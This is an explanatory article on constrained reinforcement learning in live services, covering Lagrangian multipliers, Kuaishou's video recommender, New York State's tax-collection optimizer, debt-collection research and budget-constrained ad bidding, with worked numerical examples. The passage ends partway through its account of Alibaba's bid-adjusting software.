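# Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Deployed Recommendation and Advertising Systems

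## What is constrained reinforcement learning, and how does it work inside a live service?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximize the total over time. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program must also keep other totals above or below set levels. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) lists earlier applications in electricity grids, communication networks, robotics and finance. Companies and one US state have applied this approach, or closely related methods, to video feeds, phone notifications, ad auctions, the delivery of housing ads and the collection of overdue taxes.

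Operators add limits because one number rarely captures everything they want. Tessler and colleagues note that a program that maximizes a reward often learns to exploit loopholes in it. Watch time, for instance, is only a proxy for whether people value a video feed, and a feed could in principle raise it with videos that nobody likes or shares.

### One session in a video app

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023), by engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, treats each visit to the app as one sequence of decisions, from when a user opens the app until she leaves. At every step the system has a description of the situation, called the state. In Kuaishou's live version, the state covers the videos the user has recently seen and how she responded, her device and location, and features of the candidate videos. The system's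 action amounts to choosing the next video, though strictly the model outputs a list of numbers for the user's predicted tastes. A ranking function scores every candidate against that list, and the top scorer plays. The reward is the user's response, which includes how long she watches and whether she shares, downloads or comments. Her response also feeds into the next state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs probabilities, so the same state can lead to different videos.

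Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less. Cai and colleagues used 0.95 in one experiment, so a second of watch time ten videos from now counts for about 60% of a second now. They used 0.99 in another, which raises that to about 90%.

A value function estimates the discounted total that a policy will collect from a given state onward. It lets the system account for what happens after the next video. Suppose a user would watch one video for 60 seconds and then close the app, or watch another for 40 seconds and reach a state with a value of 100. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first video is worth 60 and the second 40 + 0.95 × 100 = 135. A recommender that scored each video only on its own watch time would pick the first.

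Many of these systems train two models together, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function). The critic learns from single steps of a session, because the value of a state must equal the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The actor then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic estimated.

### Putting limits on the totals

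A constrained Markov decision process is this same model with several rewards instead of one. Write V₀(π) for the expected total of the main reward under policy π, and V₁(π), V₂(π) and so on for the expected totals of the others. The problem is then:

maximize V₀(π) over all policies π, subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

Each cᵢ is a threshold. For Kuaishou, V₀ is watch time and the thresholds are minimum levels of other responses, such as shares and comments. An upper limit on something undesirable fits the same form with the sign reversed.

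The limits apply to expected totals, which are averages over sessions and users. A policy can satisfy all of them while some group of users falls far below the minimum, as long as other users bring the average up enough. An operator who wants a guarantee for each user or group has to add it as a separate limit.

The standard way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns limits into prices. Each limit gets a multiplier λᵢ, never negative, and the program maximizes

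L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ).

For any fixed set of multipliers, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the main reward plus λᵢ times each of the others, so existing training software works on it unchanged. The method repeatedly improves the policy for the current multipliers, measures each Vᵢ, and then raises λᵢ if Vᵢ is below its threshold or lowers it if Vᵢ is above. If a constraint is easily met, its multiplier eventually falls to zero and the constraint stops affecting the policy.

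Tessler and colleagues built this loop into actor-critic training. At every step, their algorithm multiplies a penalty by the multiplier and subtracts the result from the reward. It updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest.

### A two-video example

A feed with only two videos shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. Video A gives 60 seconds of watch time and 0.01 likes per view, while video B gives 40 seconds and 0.05 likes. The operator wants to maximize watch time while averaging at least 0.03 likes per view.

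Always showing video A averages 60 seconds and 0.01 likes per view, which breaks the limit of at least 0.03 likes. Always showing video B meets the limit with 0.05 likes but averages only 40 seconds. If the policy shows A with probability p and B otherwise, it averages 40 + 20p seconds and 0.05 − 0.04p likes per view, so the limit allows p up to one half. The average time rises with p, so the best policy shows each video half the time and averages 50 seconds per view.

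With a multiplier λ, in seconds per like, A scores 60 + 0.01λ and B scores 40 + 0.05λ. The two are equal at λ = 500, where both score 65. This value matches the actual tradeoff, since raising the floor by 0.01 likes per view reduces watch time by 5 seconds per view. But no fixed λ makes the best policy, an even mix of A and B, the only one with the highest score. At 499, A scores 64.99 and B scores 64.95, so a program that maximizes the score always shows A. At 501 it always shows B. At exactly 500 every mix scores 65, including those that fall below the floor.

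In constrained problems generally, even the correct multiplier can lead to the wrong behaviour once it is fixed. The best policy under limits may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained Markov decision processes. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found the same problem in a patrol task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much as possible in a third place. Depending on the weights, a robot that maximizes the weighted reward either neglects at least one region or stays in one permanently. At the single point where the weights balance, every possible behaviour scores the same.

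This is compatible with a well-known theorem, although the two can seem to conflict. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the constrained problem and its priced version have the same optimal value, and that constraints and hand-picked weights produce the same set of trade-offs. In the two-video case, the priced version does give the correct value, 65 − 500 × 0.03 = 50 seconds, but it doesn't single out a policy that achieves it.

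The operator can solve this by continually adjusting the multiplier. Suppose it starts at zero and changes once a day by 1,500 times that day's shortfall in likes per view. At first the policy shows only A, falls short by 0.02, and the multiplier rises by 30 a day. After seventeen days it reaches 510 and the policy switches to B. B exceeds the floor by 0.02, the multiplier drops to 480, and from then on the two videos alternate daily. No single day averages 0.03 likes per view, but the long-run average approaches it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory that records the accumulated shortfall and triggers a switch when the shortfall gets large. They prove that if some policy can satisfy every limit with a margin, and a few technical conditions hold, a policy run this way meets its limits in the long-run average with probability one and comes close to the best achievable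 reward.

The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. In the example, the method never makes up the shortfall from the first seventeen days, and after 100 days the average is still only 0.0268. The guarantee also holds only while the multiplier keeps updating. An operator who freezes the policy on any given day gets all A or all B, which matters for any service that trains a model and freezes it before deployment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose feeding the multiplier to the policy as part of the state, training in advance for the whole range of multipliers, and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment.

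Researchers disagree about how reliably plain multiplier updates settle. Tessler and colleagues prove that their scheme, with a fast policy and a slow multiplier, converges to a policy within the limit under certain assumptions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a simulation with one state and two actions, nearly the two-video case, in which that same ordering leaves the policy swinging between its extremes. Reversing the speeds works there, though slowly. On larger problems, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations of the limit during training to oscillation and overshoot. The usual update reacts late because it responds only to accumulated shortfall, so they add one term for the current shortfall and another for how fast it is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance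 the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still report oscillations and frequent violations with both the classical update and the PID version. Their own controller cut violations by up to 74%.

This problem is probably less serious in a real feed than in the example. The example has only one kind of user, so the whole audience switches from A to B at once. In a feed with many kinds of users, each kind switches at a different weight on likes, so raising the weight moves them a few at a time. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* also shows that, under standard conditions, a problem with K limits on long-run averages has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most K states. A service with three limits and millions of states would therefore need to randomize in at most three of them. The harder practical problem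 is finding the right weight and noticing when it needs to change.

### Four different things called "constrained"

Engineers use the word for at least four arrangements, and they do not give the same assurance.

A hard limit removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers action masks and shields alongside Lagrangian methods in its chapter on safety. A mask removes options, while a shield replaces an unsafe choice. If a user has already received the day's maximum number of notifications, the software removes "send" from the options, however high the predicted engagement. This works only for things the system can check before it acts. It can't enforce an average of 0.03 likes, because an average is not a property of any one video. The nearest hard limit in the example would be to ban video A, which meets the floor but loses 10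 seconds a view compared with the best mixture.

A learned multiplier makes the constraint a soft limit, since the policy can violate it on any given day if the gain in reward is large enough. But the threshold stays in the optimization problem, and the penalty keeps rising for as long as the policy fails to meet the threshold.

A fixed weighted sum is softer still. The operator picks a weight, say 300 seconds per like, and the calculation no longer includes a threshold. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that weights are hard to tune. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, and none of the 20 penalty weights they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, landed on the target. With a learned multiplier, 15 of 20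 step sizes did, at 84% accuracy against 74% for the closest acceptable weight. They concede that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked. Their second argument, about accountability, does not depend on the experiment. Anyone can check a stated threshold, and relaxing it is a visible change, whereas lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

The robot experiments of Tessler and colleagues are a useful check on how well this holds in reinforcement learning itself. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and compared the learned multiplier with four fixed weights, one of them zero. The same fixed weight had very different effects on different robots. A weight of 0.1 cut one robot's score from about 2,990 to slightly below zero, but another's only from 1,313 to 1,012. For the humanoid, none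 of the four fixed weights met the limit, while the learned multiplier did, at 24.3%. But the learned multiplier finished slightly over the limit on three of the six robots, by as much as 1.7 percentage points. On one of those three, training with no penalty had stayed under the limit and scored more than five times as high.

Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed weights for preferences, where no clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable. Much of what a video feed balances may be of this kind.

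The search for Pareto-optimal trade-offs uses neither a threshold nor a ranking of goals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every goal and better on one. When nobody can state the right trade-off in advance, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, recommend computing a set of such policies so that the people responsible can choose by looking at real outcomes, instead of leaving engineers to guess at weights. In the two-video feed, every mixture of A and B is Pareto-optimal, from 60 seconds and 0.01 likes to 40 seconds and 0.05, including the mixtures that break the limit, so someone still has to choose among them. When Cai and colleagues ran a Pareto method on a public dataset of short-video sessions, it produced the fewest "hate" responses of any method they tried, but 7.4%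 less watch time than a model that simply imitated the logged recommendations. That trade-off is valid, but it is wrong for a company whose main goal is watch time.

### Learning from logs, testing on users

In its basic form, reinforcement learning works by trial and error in the real environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is often impractical because collecting the data can be expensive or dangerous. On a live service, it also exposes users to the system's mistakes. Offline learning avoids this by training on data from an earlier policy, such as months of recorded sessions.

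The drawback of learning from logs is distribution shift, a gap between the conditions in the training data and those the policy meets in use. Levine and colleagues count it among the central challenges of offline learning. Part of the gap comes from the policy itself. The logs show how users reacted to the old feed, but a new policy leads users to situations the old one seldom produced, where the value function is little better than a guess. Changes in users' tastes and in competitors also contribute.

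For limits the consequences can be abrupt. Say the logs put video B at 0.05 likes per view, but live users give it only 0.04. The half-and-half policy now yields 0.025 likes and misses its floor. A fixed weight of 500 no longer balances the two videos and selects A every time, for 0.01 likes. A multiplier that keeps updating climbs toward the new balance point, about 667 seconds per like, and the mixture drifts to one part A and two parts B, which restores the 0.03 average at a cost of just over 3 seconds a view. It can do this only if someone measures likes on live traffic and passes the figure back. A multiplier that learned its value from logs and then stopped is just another fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues make the same concession about constrained training generally: a limit that a model satisfies on its training data need not hold on new data. (Penalties, they add, generalize no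 better.)

Engineers can also use logs to estimate how a new policy would perform before anyone sees it. Cai and colleagues weighted each logged view by the probability that the new policy would have made that choice, divided by the probability under the old one. If the old feed showed A in 80 of 100 views and B in 20, engineers evaluating the half-and-half policy would count each view of A 0.625 times and each view of B 2.5 times. This gives the correct average watch time of 50 seconds. Rare actions get huge weights that make the estimate noisy, so practitioners cap them. A cap of 2 gives 51.1 seconds in this example, which slightly overestimates the new policy's watch time. If the old feed never showed B, reweighting cannot show what users would have done with it.

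Most academic work stops at this stage. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 70% of published recommender-system studies relied on offline evaluation, largely because it requires no users or live deployment. The paper adds that offline evaluation is useful only if results on old logs predict performance on a live service, and that poor protocols can make this assumption even less reliable.

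An A/B test replaces the assumption with a measurement. The operator randomly assigns users to the old system or the new one and compares the two groups over the same period, so that a holiday or a viral video affects both alike. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), such experiments need millions of users to detect small effects, take weeks, and risk giving some users a worse service. In practice, operators use offline estimates to eliminate most candidates and test only a few on live traffic.

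Only the operator can run such a test, because only the operator controls what its users see, so nearly all the published evidence on these systems comes from the companies and agencies that built them. Random assignment makes the test much better than a before-and-after comparison, but the operator still chooses the baseline, the metrics and the duration, and decides whether to publish. In Kuaishou's test, which is fairly typical, Cai and colleagues split users at random into buckets, trained the competing models for a couple of days, froze them, and measured their performance within one day against the platform's default ranking model. On a platform of that size, a day is long enough to detect small differences but too short to show whether people tire of the new feed. The live results are given as percentage differences from the default model, without numerical floors, so a reader can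 see which responses rose or fell but not whether any of them met a limit.

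## How did New York State build legal and staffing limits into tax collection?

The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. In December 2009 it began using a system, built with IBM, that recommends what to do next about each debtor. The system is designed to bring in as much money as possible over time, within the law and with the staff available. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the design, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports the first year's results. Nearly everyone who wrote these papers worked for IBM or the department.

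Miller and colleagues explain that the department previously routed cases by broad rules, such as sending every business debt above a certain size to field agents. In the call center, every case went from a phone call to a warrant and then to a levy or wage garnishment. A warrant here is a tax lien, and a levy is a legal notice requiring a third party, such as a bank, to hand over the debtor's money. A phone call would have settled many of the debts that went to the field. Other cases sat in the call center so long that the business had often closed by the time a field agent took over.

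State law partly determines the order of the steps. The department must file a warrant before it can levy a bank account, garnish wages or seize other assets. Under the state's tax law, as reproduced by FindLaw, an officer files the warrant within five days of receiving it and obtains a judgment, which the department can enforce like a civil court judgment. A warrant may therefore bring in little at first but make later actions possible, which is why the builders chose a method that accounts for the later effects of each action.

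### Cases, actions and limits

The state of a case consists of about 200 features, including the balance owed, payments in the past year, bankruptcies and the days since the last warrant. The engineers made the model separate cases first by who holds them and whether they have a warrant. For example, a case might be in the call center without a warrant or in a district office with one. The reward is the money collected, with later payments discounted.

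Abe and colleagues list the actions that the system could recommend, with the average staff time for each and a daily cap. The main ones were:

| Action | Staff hours per case | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Wage garnishment | 0.01 | 10 |
| Field visit | 0.625 | 5,000 |
| Transfer to a district office | 0 | 5,910 |
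| No action | 0 | 100,000 |

The system could also transfer cases to specialized teams. Its list of actions did not include seizure, although the law allows seizure once a warrant is in place.

Department staff wrote about 300 legal and business rules that limit what the system can do in each case. One forbids a levy unless the taxpayer has at least one perfected (legally effective) warrant. Another bars letters to invalid addresses, and a third stops mail to anyone with an active 30-day promise to pay. For every case, a separate program called a rules engine marks each action as allowed or forbidden, and the system can choose only allowed actions.

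All cases draw on the same limited staff hours. In Abe and colleagues' example, the call center has 225 staff hours a day, enough for 2,500 levies or about 1,600 phone calls, so a call takes about one and a half times as long as a levy. The optimizer cannot plan more work than the hours allow, whatever the expected revenue. But the time per action is an average from past records, so the actual work on a given day can still take longer than planned.

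A staffing limit has to hold every day, across all the cases open at the time, whereas the usual limit in a constrained Markov decision process applies to a total over a whole sequence of decisions. Abe and colleagues therefore limit the staff time that actions use across the whole population at each point in time. They assume that the mix of cases stays roughly stable, because today's actions will not change the taxpayer population much. This lets them calculate the best allocation directly, without adjusting a multiplier by trial and error.

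### Why a warrant's value depends on levy staff

Suppose the department is deciding what to do about 1,000 identical cases without warrants. If it issues warrants now, a levy next month would bring in $500 per case. The alternative is a letter, which takes the same staff time as a warrant and would bring in $300 per case. (The dollar amounts are invented, and the example ignores discounting and any money that a warrant brings in by itself.)

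Levying all 1,000 accounts would take 90 hours. If the staff have those hours free next month, each warrant is worth $500, more than the letter. If they have only 45 hours free, they can levy half of the accounts, so a warrant is worth $250 on average, which is less than the letter.

Ordinary reinforcement learning values each later state by the best action available there, as if every case could receive it, so it values the warrant at $500 regardless of staffing. In the 45-hour example, the department would issue 1,000 warrants, and 500 debtors would have liens on their records with no levy to follow. The New York system instead values the later state by the action a case can be expected to receive once the available hours are divided among all cases.

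### How the system learns

The training data came from past cases. The department kept profiles of more than two million taxpayers, and the engineers typically trained on a couple of hundred thousand of them, using five to ten snapshots of each.

Cases don't move in equal steps. One debtor might pay a week after a letter, while another pays a year after a warrant. The algorithm, a version of an older method called advantage updating, therefore compares actions by their gain per unit of time. In the ordinary version, the advantage of action a in state s is

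A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′)] / Δt,

where Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward from taking action a and choosing well afterwards, the maximum runs over all possible actions a′, and Δt is the time until the next snapshot. An action's advantage is zero if it is the best available and negative otherwise. The New York version replaces the best action with the one that the case would get under the limits.

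Training alternates between estimating and allocating. A regression program first splits the cases into segments that respond similarly to collection actions, and estimates what each action is worth in each segment. A second program then decides how many cases in each segment should get each action. If M(x, a) is the number of cases in segment x that get action a, and R(x, a) is the estimated value of that action there, it solves this problem:

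maximize Σ R(x, a) · M(x, a), subject to the staff hours available and to every case getting exactly one action, which may be "no action".

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even at this scale. The solution feeds into new estimates of long-run value, the regression runs again, and the cycle repeats. The first round counts only immediate payments, so it undervalues warrants. Each later round includes one more future step.

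For one group of call-center cases without warrants, the trained system recommended 5,103 warrants and no action on the other 152. The model had defined this group partly by whether the debtor had at least one source of money that the state could reach, which a levy requires. Abe and colleagues take this as a sign that the look-ahead works, which is plausible, but it is a single example that they chose.

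The researchers also tested whether including the limits during learning works better than applying them only when allocating actions. On records of charity mailings, including them during learning raised the estimated reward by a further amount equal to about 4% of what the original mailing policy earned. On data from the department store Saks Fifth Avenue, it was also significantly better in the later rounds. But neither dataset came with staffing limits, so the researchers made them up. For tax collection, they compared the system only with the department's past policy, using reweighted historical records. They estimated that the new policy did much better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from anticipating staff shortages and how much from using data to target debtors.

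### From the rules engine to the optimizer and back

Each week the system reviews taxpayers whose records have changed or whose next review is due. The rules engine marks the allowed actions for each one. The optimizer then groups cases that share a model segment, a current office, a possible district office and a set of allowed actions, and divides the available staff hours among these groups.

In New York, people write the rules about which actions are allowed. The optimizer then produces rules for choosing among those actions, such as "send a warrant to cases with these features", which a rules engine can carry out. In older collection systems, people also wrote the rules for choosing actions, and statistical models only supplied scores for those rules to use.

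Another program then adjusts the recommendations to avoid conflicts. For example, the department may not want to send taxpayers with linked cases to different offices. Call center agents see the recommended actions on their screens, while agents in the specialized teams receive the cases transferred to them. According to Miller and colleagues, the system handled more than 30,000 automated actions a week and passed another 8,000 pieces of work to people.

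Within a group of matching cases, the policy assigns each action with a fixed probability, so two debtors with almost identical records can get different treatment because staff time ran out. In one segment of 1,625 cases, the system sent 201 to a district office and recommended no action for the rest, even though the debtors appeared able to pay.

The limits also have to be kept up to date. The department could not replace call center staff who left in 2010, and staffing did not return to expected levels until October. The weekly allocation can use the latest staff hours, but the learned value of a warrant still depends on the hours assumed in training. Miller and colleagues do not say whether the team retrained the model for the smaller staff.

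### What happened in the first year

Collections rose by $83 million, or about 8%, from 2009 to 2010. Because the usual annual rise was 2–4%, Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40–50 million of the increase. They extend that gain over three years to project $120–150 million. IBM had put about $5 million into research, and the state had spent about $4 million. In May 2010, before any full-year results, Route Fifty's *NY turns $10 million investment into $1 billion in savings* (2010) reported that the department expected an extra $100 million over three years.

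This is a before-and-after comparison by the people who built the system, and the estimated gain depends heavily on how much collections would have grown without it. Subtracting normal growth of 2–4% from the $83 million increase leaves $43–63 million, so the builders' estimate is fairly cautious by that standard. But collections had grown by 6% in 2009, and subtracting another 6% would leave only about $22 million. The department, however, had forecast growth of just 3% for 2010, nearly all of it from the new system. If that forecast was right, the system accounts for almost the whole $83 million.

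A new program in 2009 gives reasons to discount the 6% figure. It required banks to match their account holders against the state's list of debtors, which revealed many new accounts to levy. Levies supplied almost a third of that year's increase, and the department expected the effect to fade. The matching also makes the levy results for 2010 harder to interpret, because it changed the set of accounts the state could reach shortly before the system started.

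Miller and colleagues also argue that the aftermath of the recession should have held collections back, but the history they describe gives limited support for this in 2010. The 2001 recession had no real effect on collections in the first year of recovery, and they fell only in the second. The comparable second year would be 2011, which their results do not cover.

The figures for individual actions are more informative. Revenue per warrant rose by 22% while the number of warrants fell by 9%, and revenue per levy rose by 11% with 3% fewer levies. Dropping the least productive actions can explain only part of these gains. Even if the dropped actions would have brought in nothing, removing them would have raised the average by only about 10% for warrants and 3% for levies. Either the system chose better cases or something else, such as the economy or the bank matching, made the remaining actions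 more productive.

An A/B test that left some cases under the old rules for a year could have separated these explanations. The system could run two models side by side until one was clearly better, but this would compare two versions of the new system, and neither paper reports a result from it. The investment probably paid for itself, since even $22 million is more than twice the combined cost, but how much the system added is much less certain.

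### What is known about the debtors

The drop in warrants and levies is the main evidence that debtors benefited. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in a short summary also titled *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these actions. Miller and colleagues mention only "thousands" of people. The larger figure may be a count of actions rather than people, since one person can receive both a warrant and a levy.

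Neither paper reports hardship, complaints, mistaken levies or results by income. Miller and colleagues argue that the old process was unfair because it treated a first-time debtor like a chronic one, and that the new system can distinguish between them. But the system maximizes revenue rather than fairness. Shaun Barry of IBM, for example, said in Government Technology's *New York State Pursues Delinquent Taxes With Analytics Tool* that it may make more sense to pursue a business that owes $10,000 than one that owes $100,000 if the larger debtor has no means to pay.

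The New York State Comptroller's *State Audits by Agency or Authority* lists an August 2021 audit of the department's efforts to collect delinquent taxes and a March 2023 follow-up. Both appeared more than ten years after the first-year results, and neither title mentions the optimizer.

### Consumer debt and policies that people can inspect

Private lenders face a similar staffing problem. Wang's *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming* models the daily choice of which debtors to call when the number of calls is limited. *A reinforcement learning based collection approach*, by Tozlu, Vardarli and colleagues, applies offline learning to the same choice at a bank whose existing system picks customers by risk segment and days overdue.

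Other researchers have focused on whether a person can understand the policy. In *Optimal recovery of unsecured debt via interpretable reinforcement learning*, Mark, Chehrazi and colleagues (2022) train a policy to follow two common-sense rules. A debtor should get at least as strong a collection action as another who is equally likely to pay but owes less, or who owes the same amount but is more likely to pay. Such policies are called monotonic because the strength of the action moves in only one direction as the balance or the repayment rate rises.

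An ordinary neural network can break these rules, especially where data are sparse. Mark and colleagues warn that the resulting errors would mostly affect minorities. They add a penalty during training whenever the policy's action rises with the repayment rate or falls with the balance, which makes monotonicity a soft limit. A lender could then explain the policy to an auditor or a court.

Mark and colleagues trained 50 pairs of policies, one with the penalty and one without, on simulated debtors who owed up to $200. All 50 policies with the penalty followed the rules in at least 99% of the situations where they took action, while none of the others did. The two versions collected almost the same amount. The penalized policies also came closer on average to the known best solution, which Chehrazi, Glynn and Weber (2019) derived in *Dynamic Credit-Collections Optimization*. Mark and colleagues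 tested the method only in simulation and report no deployment.

New York's system is easier to inspect than a neural network because its output is readable segments and counts. But neither paper on the system describes a requirement to treat similar cases consistently in this sense. The monotonic method also doesn't address New York's staffing problem, because it handles each account separately.

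A policy that is easy to explain can still be harsh. In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan microfinance debt collection. The learned strategies worked best for borrowers from good socio-economic backgrounds who missed payments, while the lender's original, intense strategy was more effective for everyone else. A system that maximized repayment would therefore keep the most pressure on poorer borrowers. The monotonic rules would not prevent this. If poorer borrowers are less likely to pay on their own, the rules would call for at least as much pressure on them as on better-off borrowers with the same debt.

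## How do advertising systems keep automated bids within a budget and a target return?

Bidding software has to spend an advertiser's money before anyone knows what ad space will come up for sale later in the day. When someone opens a page or an app, the platform auctions the ad space within a fraction of a second. Advertisers bid for an impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person. Under auto-bidding, the advertiser states only a goal and some limits, such as "the most sales for 1,000 yuan a day, with at least 4 yuan of sales per yuan spent". The software predicts what each impression is worth, usually from the chance of a click or a purchase, and bids accordingly.

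Most published work assumes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bids 3 yuan, an advertiser wins and pays 3 yuan whether she bids 4 or 40. Her bid therefore determines whether she wins but not how much she pays. An advertiser who knows the most an impression is worth to her can simply bid that amount.

### From a budget to a bid

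Let vᵢ be the value of impression i and pᵢ its price, the highest rival bid. Let xᵢ be 1 if the advertiser wins it and 0 if she does not. With a budget B, her problem is:

maximize Σ xᵢvᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢpᵢ ≤ B.

The Lagrangian method prices the budget with a multiplier λ, which turns the problem into maximizing

Σ xᵢvᵢ − λ(Σ xᵢpᵢ − B) = Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − λpᵢ) + λB.

Each impression now has its own term. It is worth winning when vᵢ is greater than λpᵢ, or in other words when its price is below vᵢ/λ. In a second-price auction, a bid of exactly vᵢ/λ wins those impressions and no others, so the rule is

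bid = value / λ.

The multiplier λ is the lowest value per yuan that the advertiser will accept. Raising λ lowers bids, so setting it too high leaves money unspent and setting it too low uses up the budget early.

Take four impressions and a budget of 5 yuan, with λ set to 1.8:

| Impression | Value | Price | Value per yuan | Bid at λ = 1.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 5.56 | loses |
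| Second | 8 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.44 | wins |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 2.00 | 3.33 | wins |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.22 | loses |

The bidder spends exactly 5 yuan and gets a value of 14, the most that amount can buy here. Any λ between 1.67 and 2 would give the same result.

If all prices fall by 10%, the first impression costs 5.40, so the bidder wins it as well at the same λ and spends 9.90, almost twice the budget. If prices instead rise by 20%, the third impression costs 3.60, so the bidder wins only the second and leaves more than half of the budget unspent.

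Real platforms prevent this overspending by stopping bids automatically once the money runs out, which makes the budget a hard limit (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*). This protects the budget but not the value the bidder gets from it. Suppose each row of the table stands for thousands of small impressions spread evenly over the day. After the 10% fall in prices, a bidder that keeps λ at 1.8 runs out of money about halfway through the day with a value of 12.1, when 14.9 was possible. After the 20% rise, it ends with 8, when 12.3 was possible. Systems adjust λ during the day to avoid these losses.

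### Adding a target return

Many advertisers also want the total value to be at least L times what they spend. This adds the condition Σ xᵢvᵢ ≥ L Σ xᵢpᵢ. With a second multiplier μ for the new limit, the contribution of each impression becomes

xᵢ[(1 + μ)vᵢ − (λ + μL)pᵢ],

and the same reasoning as before gives

bid = (1 + μ) · value / (λ + μL).

If the return limit is slack, μ is zero and the bid is again value/λ. If the budget is slack, λ is zero and the bid is (value/L) · (1 + 1/μ), which is always more than value/L. The bid can exceed value/L because the return limit applies to the total across impressions, so cheap impressions can make up for expensive ones.

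In the four-impression example, suppose the budget is raised to 15 and the required return is 2. Buying all four impressions costs 15 and brings in 28, a return of 1.87, which misses the target. Buying the first three costs 11 and brings in 24, a return of 2.18, even though the first impression by itself returns only 1.67. With λ = 0 and μ = 2, the rule bids 0.75 times the value and wins exactly those three. If prices then rise by 20%, the same bids still win all three, but the cost rises to 13.20 and the return drops to 1.82. Fixed multipliers can therefore miss the target return when prices rise, and they can exceed the budget when prices fall.

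An advertising system can enforce a budget as a hard limit, but not a return target. It knows immediately how much an advertiser has spent, but purchases come later or not at all, so it has to rely on predictions. If those are too optimistic, the advertiser can miss the target even when prices don't change.

*Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang, 2022), written by researchers working at or with Google Research, adjusts μ with a fixed formula. It scales values so that L is 1, which makes the bid v + v/μ when there is no budget limit. After each auction, μ is multiplied by exp(−α(value won − price paid)), where α is one over the square root of the number of auctions, or 0.01 for 10,000 auctions. If μ starts at 1, the first bids are twice the value. If total spending then exceeds the total value won by 100, μ rises to 2.7 and bids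 fall to 1.37 times the value. If it exceeds it by 300, bids fall to 1.05 times the value.

This version can still miss the target by a bounded amount. To remove that risk, Feng and colleagues bid cautiously at first, build up a surplus, and draw on it later. They prove that a version with both a budget and a target return never violates either one, and that its expected loss compared with perfect hindsight grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of auctions. The proof assumes that all auctions come from one unchanging distribution, an assumption that researchers try to relax in bidding methods for changing markets.

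### How Alibaba's software learned to adjust λ

Alibaba tried learning how to adjust λ from data. *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) treats each day as a sequence of 96 decisions, 15 minutes apart. At each step, the program takes in the time, the remaining budget, the rate of spending, the share of auctions won, the average price of those wins and the value just gained. It then raises or lowers λ by 1%, 3% or 8%, or leaves it unchanged. A neural network estimates the long-run reward of each change.

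The authors found that the obvious reward, the value won in the last 15 minutes, taught the program to spend too early. Lowering λ always wins more impressions right away, and nothing in this reward reflects the budget. In principle the long-run estimate should correct for that, because a program that overspends in the morning wins nothing in the evening. But the program kept running out of money early, so it rarely got data on what it could have won later. The usual remedy is a penalty on spending, but the authors considered its weight laborious to tune.

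They replaced the immediate reward for taking an action in a given state with the highest total value of any past day on which the program took that action in that state. Suppose the budget in the earlier example is 6 yuan and the first impression arrives in the morning. Cutting λ to 1.6 wins that impression for 6 yuan and leaves nothing for the second and third. The immediate reward is 10 for cutting λ and 0 for holding it at 1.8, but the new reward is 10 for cutting and 14 for holding, so the program learns to hold λ. Because a table of every state and action would be too large, a second neural network, called RewardNet, learns to predict the new reward.

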